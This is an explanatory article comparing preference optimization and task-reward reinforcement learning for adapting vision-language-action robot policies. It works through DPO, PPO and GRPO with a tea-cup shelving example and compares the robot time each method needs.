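# Preference Optimization and Task-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Adapting Generalist Robot Policies

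## What are the two ways of adapting a pretrained robot policy?

A generalist robot policy is a model trained on data from many tasks, and often many robots, that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. It usually needs further training before it works reliably at a given job in a given place. Developers generally first train the policy to imitate demonstrations of that job, and two approaches then go beyond imitation. Preference optimization uses pairs of attempts at the task, with one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Task-reward reinforcement learning has the policy attempt the task, scores each attempt by some measure of the task itself, and makes the actions that led to high scores more likely.

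Suppose a robot has to put a full cup of tea on a shelf. It can fail by dropping the cup, or it can get the cup there but spill tea along the counter or swing it past someone's face. A measure of only the cup's final position cannot distinguish a careful delivery from a sloppy one, but a person who watches both can. Rewards can still be used to train careful behavior if an engineer adds a penalty for spilling, and many published "preferences" come from a success check rather than a person's judgment.

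Generalist robot policies need less adaptation than they used to, but they still need some. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) write in *π0.7* that earlier models often struggled even with instructions from their own training data without task-specific fine-tuning. They report that their model can operate an espresso machine and fold laundry without that step. Physical Intelligence, which developed the model, still offers outside developers a fine-tuning service. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a cycle common to its early partners, who gather demonstrations, train, test the result on the robot and use the failures to decide what to gather next.

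### What a policy takes in and puts out

Most current generalist policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build them by training a pretrained vision-language model, which already connects images with text, to output robot movements. A typical VLA takes images from several cameras, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs commands for the joints or the hand. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a simpler model that many later experiments build on. It takes one camera image and an instruction, and outputs seven numbers for moving, turning and closing the hand. Its developers trained it on 970,000 robot demonstrations.

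OpenVLA chooses movements much as a language model chooses words. For each of the seven numbers, its developers divided the range found in the training data into 256 bins, leaving out the most extreme one percent at either end. Each bin became a token, the unit in which language models read and write. The model gives every bin an explicit probability, so anyone can compute how likely it was to make a particular movement. Long movements take many tokens, and *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes FAST+, a scheme that compresses them into a few.

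A diffusion or flow-matching policy has no bins. It produces continuous actions by gradually turning random noise into a motion. *ScaleVLA* (2026) sets out the flow-matching version. During training, the software takes a demonstrated movement A and some random noise ε, and mixes them in a randomly chosen proportion τ between 0 and 1:

(1 − τ) ε + τ A

The mixture is pure noise at τ = 0 and the demonstration at τ = 1. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To produce a movement, the policy draws fresh noise and follows its predicted direction in four steps.

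A flow-matching policy can produce different movements from different noise, which helps when a task has more than one good solution. If half the demonstrators carried the cup to the left of the kettle and half to the right, the average of their paths runs into the kettle, but a flow-matching policy can generate a path on either side. However, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) explain in *π*0.6* that such a policy does not readily provide a computable probability for the movement it made. This is a practical obstacle for both approaches to adaptation, because both shift probability toward some movements and away from others.

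Either kind of policy may output an action chunk, a short sequence of actions produced at once. In *π0* (2024), a chunk holds 50 actions. The robot usually carries out part of the chunk before it takes in a new image. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that some policies run for half a second to a second without new observations. If the tea starts to slosh just after a chunk begins, the robot can't respond until it takes in a new image.

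### Why imitation runs out

Both approaches usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the policy further to imitate demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task while the system records images and movements. Training then pushes the policy's output toward what the person did.

The weakness is that demonstrations record the states a competent person passes through, so a small mistake by the policy can move the robot into a state that hardly appears in them. There, as Zeng and colleagues explain, the policy acts on unfamiliar observations and makes further mistakes, a problem called compounding error. In the kitchen, the robot might grip a full cup a centimetre too low, causing it to tilt. No demonstrator ever held a tilted full cup, so the policy has nothing to imitate, and its next action may tilt the cup further.

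How fast the errors grow depends on the policy and on the physics. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the ratio of a policy's error during execution to its error on the demonstrations can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even for some systems in which disturbances die out on their own. The proof assumes a simple imitator, roughly one whose action varies smoothly with the state and involves little or no randomness. Action chunks, diffusion policies, or demonstrations that spread widely enough over the possible states can avoid this exponential growth. For some unstable systems, no policy design helps, and the learner must interact with the environment or the expert.

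One long-standing remedy is DAgger (data aggregation). The policy runs, an expert supplies the right action for the states it reached, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. DAgger fixes the coverage problem but requires someone who can demonstrate the recovery. Amin and colleagues also note that imitation can at best match its demonstrations. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning instead use judgments of how an attempt went, which are easier to supply.

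### Rollouts, rewards and pairs

A rollout is one attempt at a task by the policy, from the initial state to success, failure or a time limit. After each rollout, a reset returns the robot and its surroundings to a starting state. On a real robot, a reset in the cup example means refilling the cup, wiping the counter and putting the cup back within reach. In a simulator, a reset is a software command.

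A success reward records only whether the policy completed the task, or a stage of it. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a binary version, which is 1 if the rollout fulfils the instruction and 0 if it does not. A policy that rarely succeeds gets little guidance from this signal, so a shaped reward adds terms such as progress, speed or smoothness. In *VLA-RL*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a learned progress score to the success signal. They trained it on successful rollouts, using changes in the gripper's opening and moments when the hand nearly stopped as signs that the robot had finished a step. An engineer could shape the cup's reward with a bonus for approaching the shelf and a penalty for tilting, but would then have to decide how heavily to weigh spills against delay.

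A preference pair consists of two executions or action chunks, one labeled as better than the other. The label doesn't record how much better. Two rollouts that both leave the cup on the shelf can form a pair if one of them spilled less. Preference optimization measures how far the updated policy has moved from a reference policy, a frozen copy that is normally the policy after SFT, so that training on a few hundred comparisons does not greatly weaken the model's other abilities. Reinforcement learning often uses a reference policy too, but Amin and colleagues note that it is then typically the policy that collected the data.

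Methods also differ in which rollouts they learn from. On-policy reinforcement learning updates the policy only from rollouts of its current version and discards older ones. For this, VLA researchers most often use proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Both rely on the advantage, which is how much better an action or rollout turned out than the policy's expected result. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) explains that PPO trains an additional value model to estimate the expected result, whereas GRPO compares each rollout with others in a group.

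Off-policy reinforcement learning can reuse rollouts from earlier policies or from people. Offline training uses a stored dataset and collects no new data while it runs. Batched training alternates between collecting data and training. For example, the robot might attempt the cup task a hundred times on Monday with a fixed policy, then switch on Tuesday to a new policy trained overnight. Amin and colleagues trained their robots this way and call it iterated offline reinforcement learning.

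Much of the research takes place in simulation, and three names recur:

- LIBERO is a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks in four suites, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.
- ManiSkill is a simulator with a collection of manipulation tasks, among them pushing a T-shaped block into position.
- MimicGen is a system that expands a small set of human demonstrations into a large synthetic one, and researchers also use its simulated tasks as tests.

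Some newer methods replace the hand-built simulator with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the robot would see after given actions.

### Where the two approaches came from

Learning from human comparisons worked on simulated robots before chatbots made it famous. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) started from the problem that it is hard to write a reward function for a household job such as cleaning a table. A simple formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. A reward model learned to predict the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to maximize the predicted reward while people continued to compare new clips. They also tried the method on Atari games.

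Developers of language models adopted this recipe, usually with PPO as the algorithm. It required them to train a separate reward model and keep generating new text during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed both requirements with a loss, DPO, that trains the model directly on stored preference pairs. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to VLAs with trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO), which applies the DPO loss to whole rollouts.

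On-policy reinforcement learning spread through VLA research in 2025. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists VLA-RL as using PPO, SimpleVLA-RL and TGRPO as using variants of GRPO, and RIPT-VLA as using a related algorithm called RLOO. The methods also used different rewards. According to *TEMPO* (2026), RIPT-VLA rewarded only success or failure, while VLA-RL used a learned progress score. By May 2026, a large developer had adopted the sequence for finishing a model. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes SFT on many tasks, followed by on-policy reinforcement learning on task success in simulation.

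### Two choices that often travel together

Because of this history, "preferences" tends to suggest a person's opinion plus a DPO-style loss, and "reinforcement learning" an automatic score plus PPO. But the type of feedback and the update method are separate choices, and researchers have tried every combination. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, for example, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA with DPO on a simulated pick-and-place task, using a reward for completing stages of the task, rather than human judgments, to determine which rollouts were better.

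| Source of the feedback | Contrastive loss on stored data | Reinforcement learning on new rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| A person's ranking | DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues introduced it for language models | Christiano and colleagues: a reward model fitted to people's comparisons, then reinforcement learning |
| A task measure | Liu and colleagues: DPO on pairs inferred from task rewards | Lu and colleagues: PPO on success plus a progress score |

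In a very common special case of the lower left cell, a team records forty attempts to shelve the cup, pairs each failure with a success, and calls the result preference data. These pairs add no information to the original success labels. If a sloppy delivery counts as a success, the loss favours it over a dropped cup, but nothing in the pairs shows the policy that a cleaner delivery would be better. Pairs of successful deliveries ranked by a person do include that information, although the loss function may be identical.

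Some methods do not fit neatly into one cell. Zhang and colleagues say they align the policy with human preferences, but they rank rollouts with software and collect new ones before each round of training. In autonomous driving, *VL-DPO* (2026) compares DPO on human preferences with DPO on rankings from a vision-language model, which is neither a person nor a direct measure of the task. Amin and colleagues use reinforcement learning with stored demonstrations and both old and new rollouts.

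The distinction matters most when a study reports that one approach beat the other. Liu and colleagues trained both DPO and PPO on task rewards, so their experiment compares the two update methods. It can't show whether human rankings would have taught the robot anything the task reward left out.

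## How does each method turn feedback into a change in the policy?

Preference optimization and reinforcement learning can both aim to raise the expected reward while keeping the policy close to the reference policy. DPO turns that goal into a loss on stored preference pairs, while PPO and GRPO use new rollouts to estimate which actions to make more likely. In theory, both approaches can produce the same policy, but only under assumptions that don't hold for robots.

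### The shared objective

Let x stand for a starting scene and an instruction, and y for a rollout that begins there. The policy gives each rollout a probability π(y | x), and the reference policy gives it π_ref(y | x). Rafailov and colleagues began with an objective that developers already used for language models, which is to find the policy that maximizes

expected reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

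The second term contains the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over rollouts from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on rollouts that the reference policy rarely produced. A larger β penalizes this divergence more strongly.

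This objective has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it by rearranging the expression into a KL divergence between the policy and another distribution. Since a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions match, the best policy is that other distribution:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each rollout's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference policy gets a cup of tea onto the shelf in 37.5% of attempts, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At β = 0.5, the probability of each successful rollout is multiplied by about 7.4 before this division, and the success rate rises to about 82%. At β = 0.1, the success rate exceeds 99.9%.

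A robot may be unable to reach that optimum. A language model chooses every token of its output, so in principle it can produce any distribution over texts, but a robot chooses only its actions and can't fully control their results. A wet cup can slip even from a good grip. If one attempt in ten fails this way whatever the robot does, no policy can succeed more than 90% of the time, and none can match the optimum the formula gives.

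### From the objective to DPO and TPO

Z(x) is a sum over every possible rollout, which nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to make it disappear. They took the logarithm of the formula for the best policy and solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × [log π_best(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

A policy and its reference policy therefore determine a reward for every rollout, up to an additive term that depends only on the starting scene and instruction.

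Next comes an assumption about how comparisons arise. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a judge prefers rollout y⁺ to rollout y⁻ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y⁺ preferred) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an option whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. This chance depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so when we substitute the expression for the reward into this model, the β log Z(x) term is in both rewards and cancels.

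The result is easier to read with a name for the remaining quantity. Let h(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) be the log-ratio of a rollout. It is positive if the policy now makes the rollout more likely than the reference policy did. The DPO loss for one pair is

−log σ(β × [h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)])

and training minimizes its average over all pairs. This makes the recorded labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. The policy itself takes over the job of the reward model, with β × h(y) as the implied reward.

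The gradient of the loss, which training follows downhill, shows what each pair does to the policy:

−β × σ(−β × [h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)]) × [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

The term in the last brackets raises the probability of the preferred rollout and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ factor weights the pair. It is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair incorrectly and approaches 0 when the policy ranks it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that language models could degenerate when trained without this weight.

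For TPO, Zhang and colleagues needed the probability of a whole rollout, which depends partly on the policy's actions and partly on how the world responds to them. The world responds to a given action in the same way under either policy, so that part drops out of the ratio and leaves a sum over time steps:

h(y) = Σ_t [log π(a_t | o_t, q) − log π_ref(a_t | o_t, q)]

Here o_t is the camera image at step t, a_t is the action and q is the instruction. For OpenVLA, the log-probability of each action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its seven tokens. Zhang and colleagues ranked the rollouts of each task and paired each of the m best with each of the m worst, which gives m² pairs.

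Z(x) cancels only if both rollouts begin in the same state, which is hard to guarantee when a person resets the scene. Liu and colleagues say such matched rollouts are difficult to obtain in robotic tasks. If one rollout started with the cup closer to the shelf, its label may reflect the easier start rather than better actions.

### From the objective to PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning makes no use of the exact solution. The policy produces rollouts, the software estimates an advantage Â_t for each action, and the update moves the policy's parameters in the direction of

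the average of Â_t × ∇ log π(a_t | o_t)

The policy gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It doesn't require differentiating the reward, so a sensor reading or a person's yes-or-no judgment can serve as the reward.

Language model developers usually subtract the reference penalty, β × h(y), from the reward. The PPO objective that Liu and colleagues give for OpenVLA has no such term, so PPO and DPO in that experiment shared the reward part of the objective but not the penalty.

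A policy gradient is reliable only near the policy that collected the rollouts. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that repeated steps on the same rollouts often change the policy destructively. Their remedy uses the ratio ρ_t = π(a_t | o_t) / π_old(a_t | o_t), where π_old is the policy that collected the data. PPO maximizes the average of

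min( ρ_t × Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â_t )

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. For example, if the old policy chose a slow lift of the cup with probability 0.10 and the lift had a positive advantage, raising the probability above 0.12 adds nothing to the objective. If the advantage was negative, lowering the probability below 0.08 adds nothing. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the unclipped term applies when training has made a good action less likely, and the full gradient raises the action's probability again.

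Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated tasks, mostly walking and balancing. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39 because of a very bad result on one task.

PPO's clipping measures change from the policy that collected the latest batch, not from a fixed reference policy. The policy can therefore end up far from where it started after a hundred updates, even if each update stays within the limit.

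PPO gets its advantages from a learned value function V, which predicts the future reward from a given state. Training fits V to the rewards that followed in practice. At each step, the software compares the prediction before the action with the reward and the prediction after it:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The advantage is a fading sum of these differences:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

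The discount γ makes later rewards count less, and λ controls how far ahead the credit for an action extends. Suppose V rises from 0.4 as the hand approaches the cup to 0.7 once the grip is firm, then stays there until, fifty steps later, the robot knocks the cup against the shelf and fails. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the grip gets about +0.25, made up of +0.3 from its own step and about −0.05 from the collision. The collision gets −0.7. The update encourages the grip and discourages the collision, although the rollout failed.

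This works only if V is reasonably accurate. Liu and colleagues estimated V with a small three-layer network added to OpenVLA. The network takes as input the model's internal state when OpenVLA begins to output an action. They also tried a value function with its own copy of the large model, which reached comparable rewards but trained 35% more slowly and used 83% more GPU memory.

GRPO turns its comparison within a group directly into the advantage for a clipped update like PPO's. If each rollout i gets a single reward r_i at its end, every action in it receives the same advantage:

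Â_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

When several stages have rewards, Liu and colleagues normalize each reward and give each action the sum of the normalized rewards that come after it.

For a language model, a group is a set of answers to one prompt. The closest equivalent for a robot is a set of rollouts from one starting state. Liu and colleagues tried such groups, and also groups that combined rollouts from all their parallel simulations. Combining them is more convenient, but a rollout can then score above the group's mean just because it started from an easier state, such as one with the cup closer to the shelf.

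### Eight attempts at the same task

Suppose the robot tries to shelve the cup eight times from the same starting state and succeeds three times. The mean reward is 0.375, and the population standard deviation is 0.484. GRPO gives each success an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each failure about −0.77. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success has a large effect on the policy.

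The same rollouts give DPO 3 × 5 = 15 success-failure pairs. Before the first update, the policy equals the reference policy, so every log-ratio is zero. Each pair therefore has a loss of −log σ(0) = 0.693 and a weight of one-half.

If the software counts every action equally, the first DPO and GRPO updates move the policy in the same direction, though by different amounts. Each success belongs to five pairs and each failure to three, so the combined DPO gradient pushes each success up and each failure down in a ratio of 5 to 3. GRPO's advantages, 1.29 and 0.77 in magnitude, have the same ratio.

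After this, the robot soon makes eight new attempts with the updated policy under GRPO, which produce new advantages, while DPO continues training on the same 15 pairs. Each pair's weight falls as the policy makes the preferred member more likely relative to the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the numbers are as follows:

| Log-ratio gap, h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) | Loss | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
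| 10 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

At a gap of 20, the argument of σ is −0.1 × 20 = −2, and the pair has less than a quarter of its original weight. A gap of 20 would be an enormous change for a single action, but it is modest over a long rollout. If both rollouts last 100 steps, the gap reaches 20 when every action in the success becomes about 10% more likely and every action in the failure about 10% less likely.

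### A stand-in for probability in flow-matching policies

All of these formulas contain the probability of an action, which a flow-matching policy does not readily provide. *CrossVLA* (Liu, 2026) explains that the exact probability can be computed in principle by following the whole path from noise to motion and tracking how the flow stretches or compresses the space around it. However, the matrix calculations required are too computationally demanding for training.

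Researchers use the policy's training error instead. They mix an action chunk A from a stored pair with noise ε in a proportion τ, as in training, and measure how far the network's prediction is from the correct direction:

ℓ(A) = average over τ and ε of ‖ predicted direction − (A − ε) ‖²

A policy with a low error ℓ(A) on a chunk A tends to generate similar chunks, so −ℓ(A) can replace the log-probability. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the implied reward of a chunk as (β/2) × [ℓ_ref(A) − ℓ(A)], which is positive when the updated policy has a lower error on that chunk than the reference policy. With this reward, DPO lowers the error on preferred chunks relative to rejected ones.

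The approximation can fail partly because the error is related to the log-probability only through a lower bound. Raising this bound for the preferred chunk guarantees that chunk some minimum probability, but the rejected chunk's probability may not fall when its bound is lowered. The exact bound also contains a factor that varies with the chunk, the noise and τ. CrossVLA replaces this factor with a constant and absorbs it into β.

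Sampling also adds noise to the error estimates, and DPO works with small differences between them. CrossVLA averages the error at about four values of τ and fixes the random noise so that the reference policy's score is reproducible. Its β multiplies a difference in squared errors, so a value of 0.1 does not imply the same restraint on the policy as it does for OpenVLA.

The most serious risk comes from the rejected chunk. Its squared error has no upper limit, so training can keep increasing it by making the predicted direction more wrong. Because the network uses the same parameters for every motion, the damage can spread to motions that nobody rejected. Wu and colleagues warn of implausible actions that lie far from both the preferred and the rejected action.

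PPO also needs a stand-in, or a different way of generating actions, because its ratio ρ_t is a ratio of action probabilities.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that two ways of training a language model on a fixed set of comparisons give the same result if the optimization is exact and the reward model can express the same rewards as the policy. One trains the model directly on the comparisons, as DPO does. The other fits a reward model to them and then runs reinforcement learning against it. The equivalence holds however few comparisons there are. New samples from the policy add nothing in principle, because the reward model that labels them was fitted to the old comparisons.

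That argument applies only partly to robots. Swamy and colleagues assume that the effect of each action is known and certain, as it is when a language model appends a token. A robot learns something about friction and sloshing every time it moves a cup. If it is training on a task reward, each attempt also adds a label that was not in the stored data. The proof therefore doesn't imply that fresh rollouts are redundant for a robot that tries the task and checks the result.

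The main weakness of stored pairs is that they cover only states the old policy reached. If the 15 pairs teach the robot to lift the cup faster, the tea might slosh in ways that no stored rollout contains, so no comparison would cover how to respond. In on-policy training, the sloshing would appear in the next batch. Swamy and colleagues point out that the standard argument for interaction is that a policy can learn to recover from its mistakes, and that this applies poorly to a language model that cannot go back and delete a word. A robot can set the cup down and grip it again, so the argument applies well to it.

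Stored pairs also leave out some actions. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proved that any policy obtainable by fitting a reward model and running PPO also minimizes the DPO loss, but that the reverse is false. In a robot version of the paper's three-action counterexample, the robot can lift a cup by the handle, lift it by the rim or push it off the counter. The reference policy chooses each kind of lift half the time and never pushes. In the only comparison, the handle beats the rim.

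If a is the probability that the policy uses the handle and b the probability that it uses the rim, the DPO loss on this pair is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss reaches its minimum only when b = 0, and it doesn't depend on the probability of pushing the cup. A policy that uses the handle 10% of the time and pushes the cup off the counter 90% of the time therefore has the same minimal loss as one that always uses the handle. PPO with a reference penalty rules out such a policy, because the penalty is infinite for an action that the reference policy never takes.

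The counterexample shows that such a policy is possible, but not that training will usually find it. Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of one response that appeared in no comparison from 0.11 to 0.23. Their proof that PPO avoids this problem relies on a reference penalty, which the OpenVLA experiment did not use. PPO without the penalty has a different protection, because a robot that starts pushing cups off the counter will do so in its next batch of attempts and score zero.

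Refreshing the comparison pairs before each round, as Zhang and colleagues did, brings the data closer to the current policy. When the comparisons come from another policy, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fitting the reference policy to the preferred examples. Training then starts closer to the data, but this doesn't provide comparisons for states the policy reaches later.

Swamy and colleagues offer another explanation for why fresh samples work better in practice. They argue that checking a result is often simpler than producing it, so a reward model has less to learn than a policy, and reinforcement learning limits the search to policies that are good by some simple standard. They tested this on text summaries by comparing DPO on stored comparisons with DPO on fresh samples ranked by a reward model. Fresh samples gave better results on ordinary summaries, but the gain almost vanished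 for two-word summaries, which were about as simple to write as to judge.

Many robot tasks are also far simpler to check than to perform, such as placing a cup upright on a shelf, which takes hundreds of movements. Swamy and colleagues expect the benefit to grow in tasks that need longer planning, but their evidence concerns text. A robot with a reliable success sensor can already check the result, so it doesn't have to learn how from comparisons.

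### Credit for a whole rollout

TPO's label applies to the whole rollout. If the robot grips the cup badly and the cup tilts but settles back before any tea spills, the rollout still counts as a success, and the loss makes every action in it more likely, including the bad grip. Such accidents average out over thousands of rollouts because bad grips fail more often than they succeed, but when the data is 15 pairs from eight attempts, one lucky rollout supplies a third of the preferred examples.

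Long rollouts also weaken the signal at each step because, as Wu and colleagues explain, the loss constrains only the sum of the log-ratios. A gap of 20 can come from a hundred small changes to harmless movements, while the two or three actions that caused the spill stay almost as likely as before. The pair then loses most of its weight even though the fault hasn't been corrected. Processing both rollouts together can also take so much memory that some steps have to be left out. Wu and colleagues avoid these problems by constructing a comparison between action chunks at each state.

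GRPO also has the credit problem when the only reward comes at the end, because if a rollout succeeds by luck despite a bad grip, that grip gets the same +1.29 as every other action. But GRPO gets new evidence in each batch, so a bad grip that the policy repeats will soon appear in failed rollouts too. PPO's value function can separate good actions from bad ones within a rollout, as in the example of the firm grip and the later collision.

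Liu and colleagues suggest similar reasons why DPO and GRPO had lower success than PPO in their experiments. DPO may have done worse because sparse rewards make rollouts hard to tell apart and because the stored data don't match execution. For GRPO, they suspect that its advantage estimates become unstable because each action changes the scene for the next. They did not test these hypotheses separately.

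### Gaps without a limit

Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges sometimes disagree. If they prefer one rollout to another three times out of four, the loss is smallest when σ(β × gap) = 0.75. At β = 0.1, that gap is about 11, and widening it further would increase the loss.

Success labels contain no such disagreement. A delivered cup always beats a dropped one, so the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. The shrinking weight slows the gap's growth but never stops it. A person's rankings can have the same effect if each pair is judged once and similar pairs never conflict. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate and when the developer stops training, as well as on β. Lambert notes that DPO became popular for language models only after developers discovered it needed surprisingly low learning rates.

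On-policy updates shrink automatically as the policy becomes consistently successful. When every rollout in a GRPO group succeeds, every advantage is zero, so the group produces no update. Under PPO, the value function learns to predict success, so another success yields almost no advantage.

A growing gap is worrying partly because the DPO loss allows it to grow even as the preferred rollout becomes less likely. If the log-probability of the success rises by 10 and that of the failure falls by 10, the gap is 20 and the loss is 0.127. The gap and the loss are the same if the log-probability of the success falls by 10 and that of the failure falls by 30, but the successful rollout is then about 22,000 times less likely than it was.

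The lost probability moves to other outputs, and the loss doesn't control which ones. Lambert calls this preference displacement and says its practical effect on language models is not well understood. For a robot, the probability may move to motions that nobody has compared, and Wu and colleagues saw a policy collapse in this way on real hardware. Training can lower the probability of both members of a pair especially easily when they share most of their movements, as two attempts to lift the same cup do.

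Wu and colleagues counter this with an extra term for each member of the pair. If R is the implied reward of that member, the term is

−½ × [log σ(R) + log σ(−R)]

The extra term is smallest at R = 0 and grows equally in both directions, so it discourages large changes to either member. In the example above with β = 0.1, the implied rewards are +1 and −1 when the success rises, and −1 and −3 when both fall. Summed over the pair, the extra term is about 1.63 in the first case and 2.36 in the second, so the loss is now higher when both fall. The extra term also keeps the gap from growing indefinitely. For a single pair whose members can move independently, the gap settles at about 15 when β = 0.1.

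The term keeps the policy near its reference but only weakly encourages it to produce the preferred action, so Wu and colleagues add ordinary imitation of the preferred chunks. Their full loss can also take plain demonstrations. They enter each demonstration as a pair with two identical members, so the comparison cancels exactly and only the imitation and the pull towards the reference policy remain.

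### What on-policy updates waste

On-policy methods avoid several of these problems by collecting new attempts. Schulman and colleagues designed PPO to make several passes over each batch, but the ratio ρ_t and its clipping are meant for policies close to the one that collected the data. A DPO user can keep the 15 pairs from the eight attempts at the cup task indefinitely, whereas a GRPO user normally discards the attempts after one update cycle.

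GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every rollout earned the same reward, because each reward then equals the group mean. With a success rate of 37.5%, this happens in only about 2% of groups of eight. At a success rate of 5%, all eight attempts fail in about 66% of groups, and at 95%, all eight succeed in the same share. GRPO therefore learns least from each batch when the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

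PPO does somewhat better because it compares each outcome with its value function's prediction rather than with the rest of the group. If that function predicted a 60% chance of success and all eight attempts failed, every rollout has a negative total advantage and the policy changes. But if the robot has never succeeded, the value function soon learns to predict failure, and the policy has little left to learn from.

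Such groups don't yield any success-failure pairs either. But if eight failures were ranked by how close the cup came to the shelf, for example, DPO could learn from the ranked pairs and GRPO from graded rewards based on the same ranking.

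## How much robot time does each method need?

On-policy reinforcement learning can need hundreds of hours of robot time, because it discards each attempt after brief use and must collect new ones. Methods that store and reuse attempts, such as off-policy reinforcement learning, have improved real robots with as few as a hundred attempts per task, or a few hours of robot time. Preference optimization saves robot time in the same way, by reusing stored attempts. Learning from comparisons does not itself reduce the robot time needed.

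### What one attempt costs

In the tea example, the robot might spend a minute carrying the cup to the shelf, and then a person resets the scene. Someone usually has to watch, to stop the robot before it hits something and to record the result. Every attempt wears the gripper and motors a little, and some attempts break a cup. The risk of damage rises when the software varies the robot's movements to find better ones.

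Published studies usually report attempts rather than hours. The conversions below use an assumed 90 seconds per attempt, including the reset. At that rate, 128 attempts take about 3 hours, 1,280 take about 32 hours, and 21,269 take about 532 hours.

For long jobs, 90 seconds is too short. Amin and colleagues allowed their robots 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt and 600 seconds to assemble a box, not counting resets. Four robots sharing the work could finish 532 robot-hours in 133 hours, but the total number of resets and amount of wear would be the same.

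### On-policy learning on a robot's budget

The figure of 21,269 attempts comes from a simulation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-VGM*, compared PPO with an off-policy method of their own on the four LIBERO suites. Both methods started from π0.5, a flow-matching VLA from Physical Intelligence, after fine-tuning on a few demonstrations. Their version of PPO adds randomness to each step between noise and motion, which gives the steps probabilities that PPO can compare. They counted the attempts each method needed to reach 95% success, averaged over three training runs:

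| LIBERO suite | PPO attempts | Hours at 90 s | Q-VGM attempts | Hours at 90 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 21,269 | 532 | 3,969 | 99 |
| Object | 7,072 | 177 | 1,153 | 29 |
| Goal | 5,717 | 143 | 1,291 | 32 |
| Long | 13,771 | 344 | 2,518 | 63 |

PPO needed 4.4 to 6.1 times as many attempts. Each suite contains ten tasks, so 532 hours is about 53 hours per task. Wang and colleagues measured success while adding exploration noise to the robot's movements, which made the target harder to reach than it sounds. Without that noise, the starting policy already succeeded in 97% of attempts on the Object suite. The ratio between the methods is therefore a better guide to real robots than the hours are.

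In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested GRPO, an on-policy method, with a smaller budget of 2,500 simulated attempts per LIBERO suite, equivalent to 62.5 hours. GRPO raised average success from 40.5% to 44.6% when the starting policy had learned from only one demonstration of each task, and from 88.1% to 89.7% when it had learned from the full set of demonstrations.

The weak policy had far more to learn but gained only about four points. On the Long suite, its success rate rose only from 13.8% to 14.6%. Many of its groups probably contained no successes, which give GRPO no learning signal. On-policy learning can still work well, since PPO reached an average success rate of 97.4% in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, though it had many more attempts to learn from and a better starting policy.

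Real-robot training is limited by logistics as well as by the number of attempts. Jiang and colleagues point out that on-policy methods need many robots working in parallel, repeated resets, and close coordination between data collection and training. If the robot must supply a new batch after every few updates, a jammed gripper or an absent operator delays training. Amin and colleagues also say that collecting new data from real robots every few gradient steps wasn't feasible for them.

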